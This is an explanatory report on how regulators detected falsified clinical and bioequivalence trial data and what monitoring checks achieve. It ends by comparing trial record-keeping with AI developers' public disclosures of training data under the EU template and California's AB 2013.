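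FDA found that Semler Research in Bangalore had manipulated volunteers' blood samples in bioequivalence studies, and in 2016 it told the firm's clients to repeat their studies, according to Citeline's *CRO Inspection Fall-Out*. Semler sued and put its losses at about $50 million. Citeline's *The Case Of The Suspect Spreadsheet* reports Semler's claims that it never submitted false data to FDA and that the agency had relied on a spreadsheet made by a "rogue employee". Even if FDA was right, an agency that publicly declares a laboratory's work unacceptable can ruin it before any court has looked at the evidence, which is a weakness of the method.

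The Synapse case shows the European procedure from start to finish. Spain asked for a referral in July 2023, after inspectors found irregularities in study data, inadequate documentation and inadequate computer systems for managing the data at Synapse Labs in Pune. According to EMA's *Synapse*, the committee gave its opinion on 15 December 2023, confirmed it on 21 March 2024 after some companies asked for a re-examination, and sent it to the Commission, which issued the binding decision on 24 May. The case covered about 400 generic medicines. A small number stayed on the market because other data supported them, and one more was allowed to stay after the re-examination.

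EMA found no evidence that any of the suspended medicines had harmed patients or failed to work. To limit the harm that suspension could do, national authorities can postpone it for up to two years where their country has no good alternative to a medicine, but the company must deliver new bioequivalence data within one year. In June 2024, FDA also declared Synapse's studies unacceptable and downgraded the products that relied on them, as Citeline's *US FDA Deems Synapse's Clinical Trials 'Unacceptable'* reported.

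### Frauds that showed in the numbers

More recent cases have depended on FDA's own analysis of the data that companies submit. *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026), a talk by a deputy division director in FDA's generic drugs office, lists six CROs that the agency has publicly named: Cetero in 2011, Semler in 2016, Panexcell and Synchron in 2021, Synapse in 2024 and Raptim in 2025.

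Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data* estimates that clients of Panexcell and Synchron, two firms in India, lost between 100 and 200 equivalence ratings. FDA was again concerned that the firms had created false bioequivalence data, and it rejected all the data they had produced. A generic that loses its rating may stay on sale, but pharmacists cannot routinely substitute it for the original because FDA no longer treats the two as interchangeable.

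Ren describes how reviewers investigated one such case at a CRO identified only as Site A. Two groups of volunteers took the same two products a week apart, so the ratio of the generic to the original should have been about the same in both groups.

| | Volunteers 1–30 | Volunteers 31–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak concentration, generic ÷ original | 2.86 | 0.32 |
| Total exposure, generic ÷ original | 2.77 | 0.36 |

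The generic appeared to be nearly three times as strong as the original in one group and a third as strong in the other. The reciprocals of the first group's ratios are 0.35 and 0.36, almost exactly what the laboratory reported for the second group. One would expect this pattern if someone had swapped the samples of the two products in one group. The applicant offered to repeat the study at another CRO but did not explain the difference.

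Reviewers then found pairs of volunteers whose blood concentrations rose and fell along nearly the same curve, which should not happen with unrelated people. During an inspection, FDA staff found a laboratory notebook that listed such pairs. They then examined every application that used the site and checked that studies of the same product at other laboratories did not show the same patterns. They also found products that had failed with more volunteers elsewhere but passed with fewer at Site A. The notebook was an honest record even though the operation was dishonest, and FDA would have had little reason to look for others like it without the anomaly in the data.

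The best-documented case is Raptim Research in Navi Mumbai, where two FDA officials spent five days in April 2023. The evidence of falsification came later, when the agency analysed data from the firm's studies of how quickly drugs pass through donated human skin, a laboratory test that can stand in for a study in volunteers. The firm divided each donor's skin into 20 pieces, ten for each of two products, and measured how much drug came through each piece over time. In a letter to Raptim's owner dated 27 March 2025, FDA (2025) described two studies that the firm had run about a month apart for different sponsors. Eight donors in one study produced curves nearly identical to those of donors in the other. The agency found the same thing in a second pair of studies.

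Raptim replied that well-controlled tests can produce similar results. FDA pointed out that pieces of skin from a single donor varied a great deal in the same studies, so it made no sense for skin from different donors to match. Nearly all the paired measurements differed by less than 20%, and many by less than 10%. Raptim's own procedures counted a second analysis of the same sample as reproducing the first if the results were within 20% of each other, so by that standard the two donors' results looked like repeat measurements of one sample.

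Raptim had also hired an outside auditor, who reviewed its records and reported no evidence that anyone had reused samples. This did not change FDA's view, because the agency would not generally expect a firm to record how it falsified its data. FDA concluded, 23 months after the inspection, that Raptim had created false data and caused them to be submitted. It then rejected every laboratory-only (in vitro) study the firm had ever done and told applicants to repeat theirs elsewhere. Nobody had taken a drug in these studies, so the risk fell on people who later used the approved products.

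Neither sponsor could have caught this alone, since each saw only its own study. FDA could, because it held the individual measurements from both.

Medical device testing has the same problem. The FDA rejected all data from two Chinese testing firms over copied or otherwise invalid results, until the firms corrected the problems. In June 2026 it reported a rise in unreliable data from outside laboratories and told manufacturers to verify test results independently before submitting them, according to Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026). The FDA criticized three firms at that time.

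### China's order to come clean

In July 2015, China's drug regulator told companies with 1,622 pending applications to check their trial data against the original records before inspectors arrived, and either stand by each application or withdraw it. Over the next year or so, companies withdrew or the regulator refused roughly four in five of those applications.

Newspapers were wrong to report this as proof that 80% of Chinese trial data were fraudulent. A company could avoid an inspection, and the penalties for false data, by withdrawing its application, so companies whose records were merely untidy or incomplete also had good reason to withdraw. Still, without the order, hardly any of these applications would have failed because of false or poor records, and no inspectorate could have visited the clinics behind all 1,622 in a few weeks. The regulator got companies to sort their own applications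 by making it riskier to submit a false statement than to withdraw. The drugs were still awaiting approval, so most of the bad data never reached prescribing doctors.

### Harm to patients

Regulators found no evidence of harm in the GVK and Synapse cases, but harm could have gone unnoticed. If a generic blood-pressure tablet released too little drug, a patient's pressure would rise, and her doctor would probably blame the disease or the dose rather than report a faulty tablet. Many of these generics were also likely good copies, since a laboratory may fake a study to save time or money rather than to hide a failure. Reports of side effects would not distinguish the good copies from the faulty ones.

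Paul Kornak, who coordinated cancer trials at a veterans' hospital in Albany, New York, falsified medical records so that ineligible patients could enrol. One man whose true blood results should have excluded him died in 2001 after receiving chemotherapy in a trial. Kornak pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide and other charges, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to nearly six years in prison. The patient died while the trial was still running, long before inspectors would have checked its records to support a marketing application.

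### Fewer inspections, milder ratings

FDA's inspections of clinical research for drugs peaked in fiscal 2017 and then fell by nearly half, GAO found. The pandemic explains much but not all of the fall. In fiscal 2022 the agency still did 354 fewer inspections than in 2019, which officials blamed on a shortage of inspectors. FDA had only about 100 of them, and 18% of posts were vacant in the worst year. The wider research programme has since recovered to more than 1,000 inspections. *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the drug centre, whose reviewers classify the drug-trial inspections, lost a net 1,093 employees in fiscal 2025, which puts a new strain on the programme.

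During the pandemic, FDA reviewed many records remotely. None of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed preferred this. Some pointed out that a site has time to edit or create a document between the request and the upload. This objection applies to any remote review of records.

Of the drug-research inspections that GAO counted, 72% took place in the United States, but about two-thirds of investigators worked abroad in the subset of new-drug applications with usable data. FDA says it focuses on domestic sites because American data are more relevant to American patients and domestic trips use scarce staff more efficiently. Both reasons are reasonable, but they leave foreign clinics, which are the majority, less likely to be inspected.

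The ratings have also become milder. From fiscal 2012 to 2020, FDA gave 3% of the inspections its most serious rating. The yearly share was 3% to 7% until 2017 and 1% to 2% from 2018. Reviewers at the drug centre downgraded nearly 60% of inspectors' recommendations for the most serious rating, and almost never raised a milder recommendation to that level.

Six of the 15 inspectors told GAO that some sites were escaping accountability. Several said the deadline discouraged asking for the serious rating, because they then had to finish the report in five days instead of the usual 30. FDA officials answered that clinics often produce missing documents after the visit, and that conduct that looks wrong may be consistent with a vaguely worded protocol. They also suggested that trials had become better run. GAO compared the ratings but did not reassess the cases, so its figures fit both explanations.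 FDA can exclude a clinic's data whatever the rating, so a mild rating does not mean that FDA accepted the data.

Bioequivalence studies for generic drugs have produced the largest scandals in drug research, but they have had the weakest record-keeping requirements. Most are exempt from the regulations that govern other trials, and the rules that remain do not specifically require laboratories to follow the protocol or retain the study's records. An inspector who finds that a laboratory has thrown its records away may have no violation to cite. FDA cannot disqualify such a laboratory either, and much of what its inspectors notice never reaches the agency's public database. According to GAO's analysis, up to 70% of FDA's inspections of bioequivalence work fall under these limited rules. FDA put a revision on its agenda in 2020, postponed it five times, and had not published a draft by December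 2023.

### What readers of the medical literature learn

An FDA inspection may settle the agency's view of a trial without changing the published account that doctors read. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, examined this in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015). He collected FDA documents on inspections from 1998 to 2013 that had received the most serious rating. Many of the documents were heavily redacted, but he could match some of them to 57 published trials. Inspectors had found falsified data or false information in 22 of these trials and inadequate or inaccurate records in 35.

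Those 57 trials had produced 78 journal articles, only three of which mentioned the problems that inspectors had found. The other articles should have reported them, because falsification at any site is material to readers, readers could not judge its importance for themselves, and FDA did not systematically tell the journals. Some authors may have judged the problems too small to report, since a serious finding at one clinic does not necessarily overturn the result of a trial with a hundred. The study understates the number of affected trials because redactions prevented Seife from identifying many of them.

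FDA had detected the problems and had the findings in its files, but the record-keeping regime failed to communicate them to the patients and doctors who relied on the articles.

### Does the threat of inspection deter fraud?

FDA's figures cannot show how common fraud is. A year with 15 serious ratings among 609 investigators could mean that clinics are honest or that dishonest ones avoid detection, and a fall in the rate would be just as ambiguous. The list of named CROs is no better evidence of a trend. Four of its six entries date from 2021 or later, which might reflect more fraud or only the arrival of software that compares blood concentration curves across applications.

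Anonymous surveys avoid some of this difficulty because they don't depend on anyone being caught. Daniele Fanelli's 2009 analysis, *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, pooled surveys of researchers across many fields. About 2% admitted they had fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once, and about 14% said a colleague had. Researchers who falsify data may also lie in a survey, so the 2% figure is probably a lower bound.

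*False Individual Patient Data and Zombie Randomised Controlled Trials Submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021) reports the anaesthetist John Carlisle's screening of 526 trials submitted to a medical journal. Carlisle judged that 44% of the trials contained false data where the editors had a spreadsheet of each participant's values, compared with 2% where they had only summary figures. The journal was more likely to request a spreadsheet when it had grounds for worry, so 44% is not an estimate for trials in general. The figure also rests on one person's judgement. But the gap is so large that selection is not the obvious explanation for all of it. Like FDA's experience at Raptim, it suggests that individual values can reveal fraud that does not show in the averages.

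None of the frauds above came to light because somebody read an audit trail. Insiders talked, inspectors noticed physical evidence, or analysts saw that numbers matched too well. A technician who swaps two tubes before the machine measures them leaves a clean audit trail, as does the nurse who invents a reading. Audit trails can still be useful, because they may stop people from quietly editing results in the database. Nobody can count the frauds prevented this way, so the cases regulators find are the ones that the trails could not prevent.

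A rough calculation suggests whom the threat might deter. Suppose a laboratory gains *g* by faking a study, would lose *L* if FDA found out, and thinks the chance of that is *p*. Faking is a bad bet when *p* × *L* is greater than *g*. If *p* is 2%, the loss has to be more than 50 times the gain, and no ordinary fine is that large. But when FDA stops trusting a CRO, it rejects all of the CRO's relevant work. Suppose a laboratory has sold 100 studies and fakes one to save the price of running it properly. If it would lose the value of all 100, the fraud is unprofitable once the chance of discovery passes 1%. Sponsors lose too, which gives them a reason to inspect their contractors.

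The threat of disqualification matters little to a doctor who will only ever take part in one trial. It is also weaker when the person who fakes the data doesn't bear the penalty. A technician who skips a measurement is not thinking about the company's other studies. GVK's suspension and the rejection of Semler's data were well known in the Indian industry, yet regulators still found falsified or unreliable data at Synapse and Raptim. So the threat does not deter everyone, even among firms with a great deal to lose, and no available evidence establishes how many others it has kept honest.

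Drug regulation can work despite this uncertainty because it does not depend on catching every fraud. A regulator who doubts one clinic can recalculate the result without it. In CTTI's average late-stage trial, each clinic has about seven participants. Suppose one clinic invents a blood-pressure fall 20 points larger than the truth for everyone on the drug. If half the participants take the drug, the invented data shift that group's average by about a fifth of a point. Fraud on that scale can go undetected without changing the decision. A bioequivalence study lacks this protection because one laboratory measured everything, so regulators who doubt the laboratory demand a new study from a different one. In both cases the applicant has to supply trustworthy evidence, and FDA does not have to establish who did what.

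This reply works only where someone must submit data to get permission. A company generally needs no such permission to release a chatbot, although the EU now has some powers over the providers of large models. Throwing out false data also protects future patients much better than it protects trial participants. Throwing out the Albany hospital's records could keep false data out of a drug's approval, but it came too late for the man who had been admitted to the trial because of false records.

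## What the rules cost and which checks earn their cost

FDA inspectors usually visit only three to five clinics for each new drug, so sponsors do most of the checking themselves, at their own expense. The most careful estimate of what this costs is in *Examination of Clinical Trial Costs and Barriers for Drug Development*, by Sertkaya, Birkenbach and colleagues at Eastern Research Group, a consultancy working for the US health department. It used cost data from Medidata, a trial software company, and put site monitoring at 9% to 14% of a trial's cost. *Key cost drivers of pharmaceutical clinical trials in the United States* (2016), an article based on the same work, gives average phase III costs ranging from $11.5 million in dermatology to $52.9 million in pain and anaesthesia. Monitoring would then cost very roughly $1 million to $7 million per trial. The data run from 2004 to 2012 and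 are not a random sample. The ranking of costs also leaves out part of what sponsors spend on overseeing a study, so the true share may be higher.

Estimates for source data verification alone are much larger and harder to believe. *Source data verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (2024), a literature review, reports that verification accounts for 25% to 40% of trial costs and 46% of monitors' time on site. If monitoring is 9% to 14% of the budget, 46% of that is only 4% to 6%. For verification to reach 25% to 40%, monitoring would have to take up 54% to 87% of the budget.

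The savings from checking less are just as uncertain. Sertkaya and colleagues calculated that less verification would save at most about $0.2 million per trial, or 1%. A 2010 study they cite put the saving at up to 23.5% for large cancer trials, but it assumed monitors would visit every ten weeks instead of every six. Much of the cost evidently comes from sending monitors to clinics, regardless of what they check there.

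There seems to be no comparable public estimate of the cost of validating computer systems, which means testing software and documenting that it does what it should. A sponsor can spread that cost over many trials if they share a database, and a software vendor can include it in the licence fee. The cost is therefore hardest to bear for a university that builds a system for a single trial.

### What monitors correct

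*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, by Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues from TransCelerate's member companies and Medidata, is the largest study of what verification achieves. It covered 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors. The researchers credited a correction to verification if the clinic made it in response to a monitor's query, or within a set period after the monitor verified that visit's data. In the median trial, verification corrected 1.1% of the values. All methods together corrected 3.7%, and the form's automatic queries, which cost almost nothing to run, accounted for 1.4%.

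These researchers' employers stood to gain from cheaper monitoring, and the researchers could not separate important values from trivial ones in their data. Even a rate of 1.1% means 11,000 corrections per million values. How much that matters depends mostly on whether the errors are biased in one direction.

Suppose blood-pressure changes vary between participants with a standard deviation of 15 points, and 1% of the recorded changes are wrong by random amounts with a standard deviation of 30. The variance rises from 225 to 225 + 0.01 × 900 = 234, or 4%. The sponsor can make up the lost precision by enrolling about 4% more people. If those errors instead all exaggerate the drug's effect by 30 points, they shift the average by 0.3 points, and enrolling more people will not remove that shift.

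Monitors mostly find random errors. In *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012) analysed one trial with and without full verification. According to Sheetz and colleagues' summary, the main conclusions were the same, although one secondary analysis changed. Full verification had also missed four ineligible patients.

Monitors add more when the form gives no sign that something is missing. Anyone in an office can query a forgotten blood-pressure reading because the database shows an empty field, but if a participant faints at home and the clinic never enters it, no field is empty. Sheetz and colleagues found that clinics entered 11.8% of side effects, and 3.6% of serious ones, within a week after a monitor checked the relevant visit. Some of those entries would have arrived anyway, so these are upper estimates of what the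 checks prompted within that week.

The same researchers collected 1,376 major or critical findings from audits at eight companies. Only 11% concerned verification, while 39% concerned source data review, in which a monitor reads the clinic's records to judge whether staff followed the protocol, without comparing the records line by line with the form.

### Trials of monitoring

Several research groups have tested monitoring methods in randomised trials. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports the ADAMON study, which randomised 213 clinics in 11 academic trials. Half got extensive monitoring, with full verification for every participant. For the rest, monitors confirmed that every participant existed and had consented, then checked other key data for a sample, usually 20% or 50%. Clinics in this second group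 got a single visit if they were in the lowest-risk trials. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site.

Auditors who did not know how each clinic had been monitored then examined the files of 1,618 participants. They found at least one major fault in 64% of the files under extensive monitoring and 59% under reduced monitoring. After adjusting for differences between trials and clinics, the researchers estimated that the odds of a fault under reduced monitoring were 0.96 times those under extensive monitoring (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.39). They had decided in advance to accept an odds ratio of up to 1.82. At most, the extra visits could have lowered the share of participants with a fault by about eight percentage points.

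The researchers had expected faults in 5% to 10% of files. Many of the faults they found were breaches of fussy rules, such as a participant not dating her own signature, and they blamed complicated protocols for a good part of them. They also saw no sign that clinics learned from either kind of monitoring to make fewer mistakes with later participants.

One result favours extensive monitoring. Clinics failed to report 23 serious adverse events among 755 audited participants under extensive monitoring and 50 among 863 under reduced monitoring, or about three per hundred participants against nearly six. These figures are not adjusted for differences between trials, but they fit the finding that visits prompt clinics to enter events they had left out. ADAMON also excluded high-risk trials, so its results do not justify cutting visits in the first trials of a dangerous drug.

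The French OPTIMON study made a similar comparison in research of low to intermediate risk. Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, pooled the two large studies of this question in its 2021 review *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*. The risk ratio for a major or critical fault between the two regimes was 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33, and extensive monitoring cost up to 3.4 times as much. The reviewers had only moderate confidence in the result, partly because one of the studies was imprecise.

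A third experiment tested removing the sponsor's visits altogether. In *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (2020), Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues randomly assigned the 196 sites of START, an international trial of when to begin HIV treatment, to a yearly visit or none. Every site also had central monitoring and checked its own work twice a year. The researchers recorded a serious problem, such as a consent violation or a late report of a clinical event, for 6.4% of participants at visited sites and 3.8% at the others. The visits probably uncovered problems that went unnoticed at the other sites.

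START's on-site monitoring visits cost about $2 million, or about $37,000 for each additional participant with a recorded problem, and the researchers concluded that the visits were of limited value to the trial. A Swiss study of 43 research projects, *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, reported a cost of $166 per finding. The difference is weak evidence about efficiency, because the Swiss count included administrative slips of every kind and START's did not.

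Many sponsors now visit a clinic only after it accumulates warning signs, or triggers, such as late forms or too many unanswered queries. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues tested this approach in three cancer trials (*Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, 2018). For each clinic with many triggers they picked a similar one with few, and monitors visited both. They found a new major or critical problem at 88% of the triggered clinics and 81% of the others, a gap that chance could explain. Most of the problems concerned participants who had to sign a fresh consent form after small changes to the information they had received. Excluding those problems, the figures were 86% and 60%. Triggers evidently help somewhat in identifying clinics with problems, but a sponsor who relied on them would have skipped many clinics with real faults.

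### Comparing the clinics with each other

In central statistical monitoring, the sponsor's statisticians check for warning signs by comparing each clinic's data with data from all the others, without visiting the clinics. In the blood-pressure trial, they might look for a clinic whose readings vary too little, because people who invent data tend to underestimate how much real measurements vary. They might also look for a clinic whose participants never report side effects, whose visits fall on public holidays, or whose records repeat the same sequence of values for different people.

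Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A nurse who reads an old-fashioned gauge by eye will round to the nearest ten, so a run of final zeros is more likely to come from rounding than from fraud. Small clinics are also hard to judge. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average for a typical clinic's seven participants has a standard error of 15 ÷ √7, or 5.7 points. A clinic would have to differ from the rest by about 14 points to be 2.5 standard errors away, and among 106 honest clinics about one would do so by chance. The method can help a sponsor decide which clinic to visit, but it seldom proves anything by itself.

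It has nevertheless caught serious fraud. In POISE, a trial of a beta-blocker in surgical patients, central consistency checks and on-site audits exposed fraud affecting 947 of 9,298 participants, whom the investigators excluded from the analysis. *Are These Data Real?* (Al-Marzouki et al., 2005) compared a suspect diet trial with an ordinary drug trial. The diet trial's supposedly randomized groups differed at the outset far more than random assignment would plausibly produce, and the final digits of the measurements were oddly distributed. FDA reasoned similarly when it matched the skin-test curves at Raptim.

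Sheetz and colleagues cite a retrospective study in which central methods could have found 95% of what monitors found on site. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guidance on writing trial protocols, rates the evidence for central statistical monitoring above the evidence for some other kinds of monitoring. Much of this evidence is about data quality in general, and Cochrane found too few studies to establish how reliably central methods identify the clinics that need a visit.

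### Why companies went on checking everything

In 2003, six years after issuing Part 11, its rule on electronic records, FDA published guidance in which it acknowledged complaints that broad readings of the rule were raising costs and discouraging new technology. The agency left the text of the rule unchanged but said it would interpret it narrowly and would generally not enforce Part 11's own requirements on validation, audit trails, retention and copying. Records still had to satisfy the other drug regulations. FDA advised companies to decide how much validation a system needed by assessing the risk to product quality, safety and the integrity of records. For example, a word processor used only to write procedures did not need validation.

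A similar change in monitoring came ten years later. *Monitoring in practice*, a survey of British academic trials, traces it to publications from FDA and EMA in 2013 and to the 2016 revision of ICH E6, under which sponsors should take a "systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach". According to Sheetz and colleagues, FDA saw little benefit in verifying everything and recommended in its 2013 guidance that critical data be checked for a sample of participants and visits. E6(R3) goes further, and sponsors are expected to work out in advance which data and procedures are critical and to verify by sample where that is enough. In the blood-pressure trial, the readings and serious side effects would be critical, but the code for whether the nurse used the left or right arm probably would not.

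FDA had never required monitors to check every value, but Sertkaya and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of industry sponsors said they always verified the forms against the source, compared with half of academic and government organisations. They found that companies feared a bad inspection could threaten an approval worth far more than any monitoring budget, and that nobody at a large company wanted to be the person who had recommended checking less. The common trial databases were also designed for full verification. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes how the organisers of ICON6, an academic cancer trial, and AstraZeneca arranged to check the completed forms against patients' notes after the trial had reported its results and before using it to seek approval.

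Full verification has persisted despite advice to do less. Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, still listed reduced verification among ten ways to cut costs, and suggested reminding FDA's own reviewers that the agency does not require 100%. The blogger learninghealthadam, in *Why clinical trials are inefficient*, calls full verification "completely pointless". But in surveys summarised in *Appendix 4*, a supplement published by Cambridge University Press, about 60% of monitors with experience of the risk-based approach worried that it would miss serious adverse events. ADAMON's count of unreported events suggests that this worry has some basis.

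### Lean trials

The strongest case against the old rules came from RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020. Staff filled in a short online form when a patient joined and another when the patient went home, died or reached day 28, and the organisers took much of the remaining data from national health records. By June they had announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. In the published results, 22.9% of the 2,104 patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 given usual care. Many smaller COVID-19 trials from the same period ended without answering their question.

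Martin Landray, who co-led RECOVERY, is also a leading figure in the Good Clinical Trials Collaborative. The group argues that companies and hospitals interpret the international standard defensively and overload staff with paperwork, which makes trials smaller, slower and more expensive without making them more reliable. In its 2022 guidance, it asks organisers to concentrate on errors that could materially harm participants or change the result. The arithmetic of random error supports this. If careless errors in 1% of entries reduce a trial's precision as much as losing 4% of its participants, a sponsor should compare the cost of finding those errors with the cost of enrolling 4% more people.

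But RECOVERY had two advantages that many trials lack. Its main outcome was death, which national registers record independently of the hospital's form. Doctors had also used dexamethasone for decades and knew its side effects. A trial of a new blood pressure drug has neither advantage, because often only the clinic that takes a reading observes it, and the drug's side effects are less well known.

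People who fear fraud can point to another trial from the same pandemic, an Egyptian study that reported that ivermectin, a drug for parasites, greatly reduced COVID-19 deaths. Several pooled analyses included it. In 2021, outsiders who obtained the individual records found what looked like duplicated patients, and deaths dated before the study had begun. The website that hosted the paper withdrew it, and much of the apparent benefit in the pooled analyses disappeared once the study was removed. Fuller paperwork at the hospital might not have prevented this. Anyone who had examined the individual records before trusting the averages could have seen the problems, and that check takes little work.

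The monitoring experiments provide little evidence about fraud. START's researchers found no fabricated or altered data at the 99 sites they visited, but that result is compatible with fraud at as many as 3% of sites. In ADAMON, monitors under the reduced regime still confirmed that participants existed and had consented, and nobody has shown that a sponsor can safely stop making those checks.

### Where to spend the effort

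The evidence supports checking every record by computer and having people check a few. In Sheetz and colleagues' trials, automatic queries at data entry corrected more values than monitors did. Comparing clinics uses data the sponsor already holds, and it can expose fabricated data even when the form and worksheet match perfectly. Both methods cost a lot to set up but little per record, so they are worth most in large trials.

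Sending people to clinics is worth the travel costs when they check what a database cannot establish from its own contents, such as whether participants exist, whether they consented, and whether the clinic has reported serious events. The checks with the weakest record are verifying every ordinary value by hand and formally validating software that no important result depends on.

A modest sample can replace most of that work. If a monitor checks 300 values chosen at random and all of them match the source, the sponsor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the values in the database were copied incorrectly, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. The same sample size works for a database of 30,000 values or six million. However, this check cannot show whether any one clinic is dishonest, because 300 values spread over 106 clinics come to only about three from each.

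## What AI developers disclose about training data today

A monitor can check 300 randomly chosen blood-pressure readings because the sponsor has a list of every reading and the clinics have the original worksheets. A newspaper reader has only the published article, which gives the average fall in blood pressure and a paragraph on how the clinics measured it.

AI developers can likewise offer a public summary of their training data, which readers have to take on trust, or an inspectable record. An inspectable record is a log that the developer keeps while it works, detailed enough for someone with access to trace a single item through the process. For example, if a developer wrote in its summary that it removed low-quality web pages, an inspector could find in the record that version 3 of a quality filter removed one hospital's page on 9 May.

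Apart from a few open projects such as Olmo 3, AI developers publish at most a summary of their training data, and until recently they decided for themselves what to include.

### Voluntary formats

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modeled on the specification sheets that electronics manufacturers supply with each component. The makers of a dataset answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suited for, and who maintains it. The paper advises makers to read the questions before collecting anything, but nobody checks whether they do, and the answers are prose with no link to evidence. In 2022 Google researchers proposed data cards, which give readers similar information at three levels of detail: a quick overview, technical detail, and the human decisions and assumptions behind the dataset.

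The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM, published provenance standards in 2024 and later took them to the standards body OASIS. Under these standards, the supplier of a dataset fills in machine-readable fields for its issuer, source, dates, method of generation, licence, consent documents and intended use, and the fields travel with the dataset. A buyer could use them to trace the dataset as a whole, but not a single page inside it.

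Developers often don't publish voluntary documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the standard description of a model.

### The EU template

Since 2 August 2025, companies that release a general-purpose model in the EU have had to publish a summary of the content used to train it. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

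| Field | What the provider publishes | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Provider | Name, contact details and any EU representative | |
| 1.2 Model | Versions covered, release date, and any model it was built from | |
| 1.3 Size and content | One of three size ranges for each modality (text, images, audio, video), types of content, languages, latest collection date | Exact amounts and the mix of sources |
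| 2.1 Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| 2.2 Private datasets | For licensed data, only whether there is any and its modality; for other private data, names if publicly known | Who licensed what |
| 2.3 Scraped data | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour, collection period, types of site, and the top 10% of domains | The other domains, and all individual pages |
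| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on chats or on data from its other products, and which products | How much, and whose |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | The models that generated it | Prompts and quantities |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description, including of labels commissioned from people | Labelling instructions |
| 3.1 Copyright opt-outs | Steps taken to respect them | Which sites opted out |
| 3.2 Illegal content | A general description of removal measures | What the provider removed |
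| 3.3 Other processing | Optional | |

For text, the middle size range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. OPEN-1B's 450 billion tokens and Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion would both fall in this range, although Olmo 3's corpus is 13 times the size of OPEN-1B's. The think tank Open Future, which had proposed a stricter form, criticised these ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of the public training data in its modality, measured after filtering. For a model trained on 6 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 180 billion tokens. At Olmo 3's average document length, a dataset could contain more than 100 million documents and still not be named. Leaked benchmark questions or planted pages would normally be in far smaller datasets.

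A provider that scrapes the web lists the top 10% of domains by how much content it took from each. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Big sites supply a disproportionate amount of text, so the list should cover well over 10% of the content, but it would probably omit a small hospital's website. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped an unlisted site. The list covers only pages that the provider scraped itself or had someone scrape for it, so a developer that gets its web text from Common Crawl only has to name Common Crawl as a public dataset, not list the domains.

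Many of these gaps come from the allowance for trade secrets. The AI Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" without being technically detailed, and the Commission set the level of detail separately for each source. For example, it asks for little about licensed data because the licensors already know about the deal. Providers also don't have to reveal their exact data mixture. A commercial lab that ran mixing experiments like those behind Olmo 3 would have good reason to keep the results from rivals. Anyone planning data poisoning could also use a list of domains to choose which sites to attack.

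The summary was meant to help rights holders and researchers, so it should not be judged as an audit file. The Commission does not intend to check whether a provider used any particular work. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, has been able to demand fuller documentation since August 2026. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that this documentation still leaves out decisions such as what counts as safe and when to stop testing, because companies do not have to disclose them as decisions.

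### California's AB 2013

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish documentation for generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, whether or not users pay. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, it must cover twelve topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- what the data do for the system;
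- how many data points there are, as a range if necessary;
- the types of data;
- whether any data are protected by intellectual property rights;
- whether the developer bought or licensed any;
- whether they include personal information;
- whether they include aggregate consumer information;
- any cleaning or processing, and its purpose;
- when the data were collected;
- when the developer first used them;
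- whether it used synthetic data.

California's AB 2013 is broader than the EU form in one respect. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, training includes testing and validating a system, so the law apparently covers a developer's test sets.

The required level of detail is less clear. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law does not define "high-level", has no compliance mechanism and makes no provision for trade secrets. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators dropped an earlier requirement for a "description of each dataset", but the firm still doubts that a single summary of all the datasets satisfies the law. If it does, a developer could list its sources without linking any of them to a particular dataset.

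OpenAI groups its training data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says it began collecting data around 2018. A novelist could not tell from this whether her book was included. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) calls the early disclosures broad and vague, and attributes some of the secrecy to copyright lawsuits, where a detailed list could become evidence against the company.

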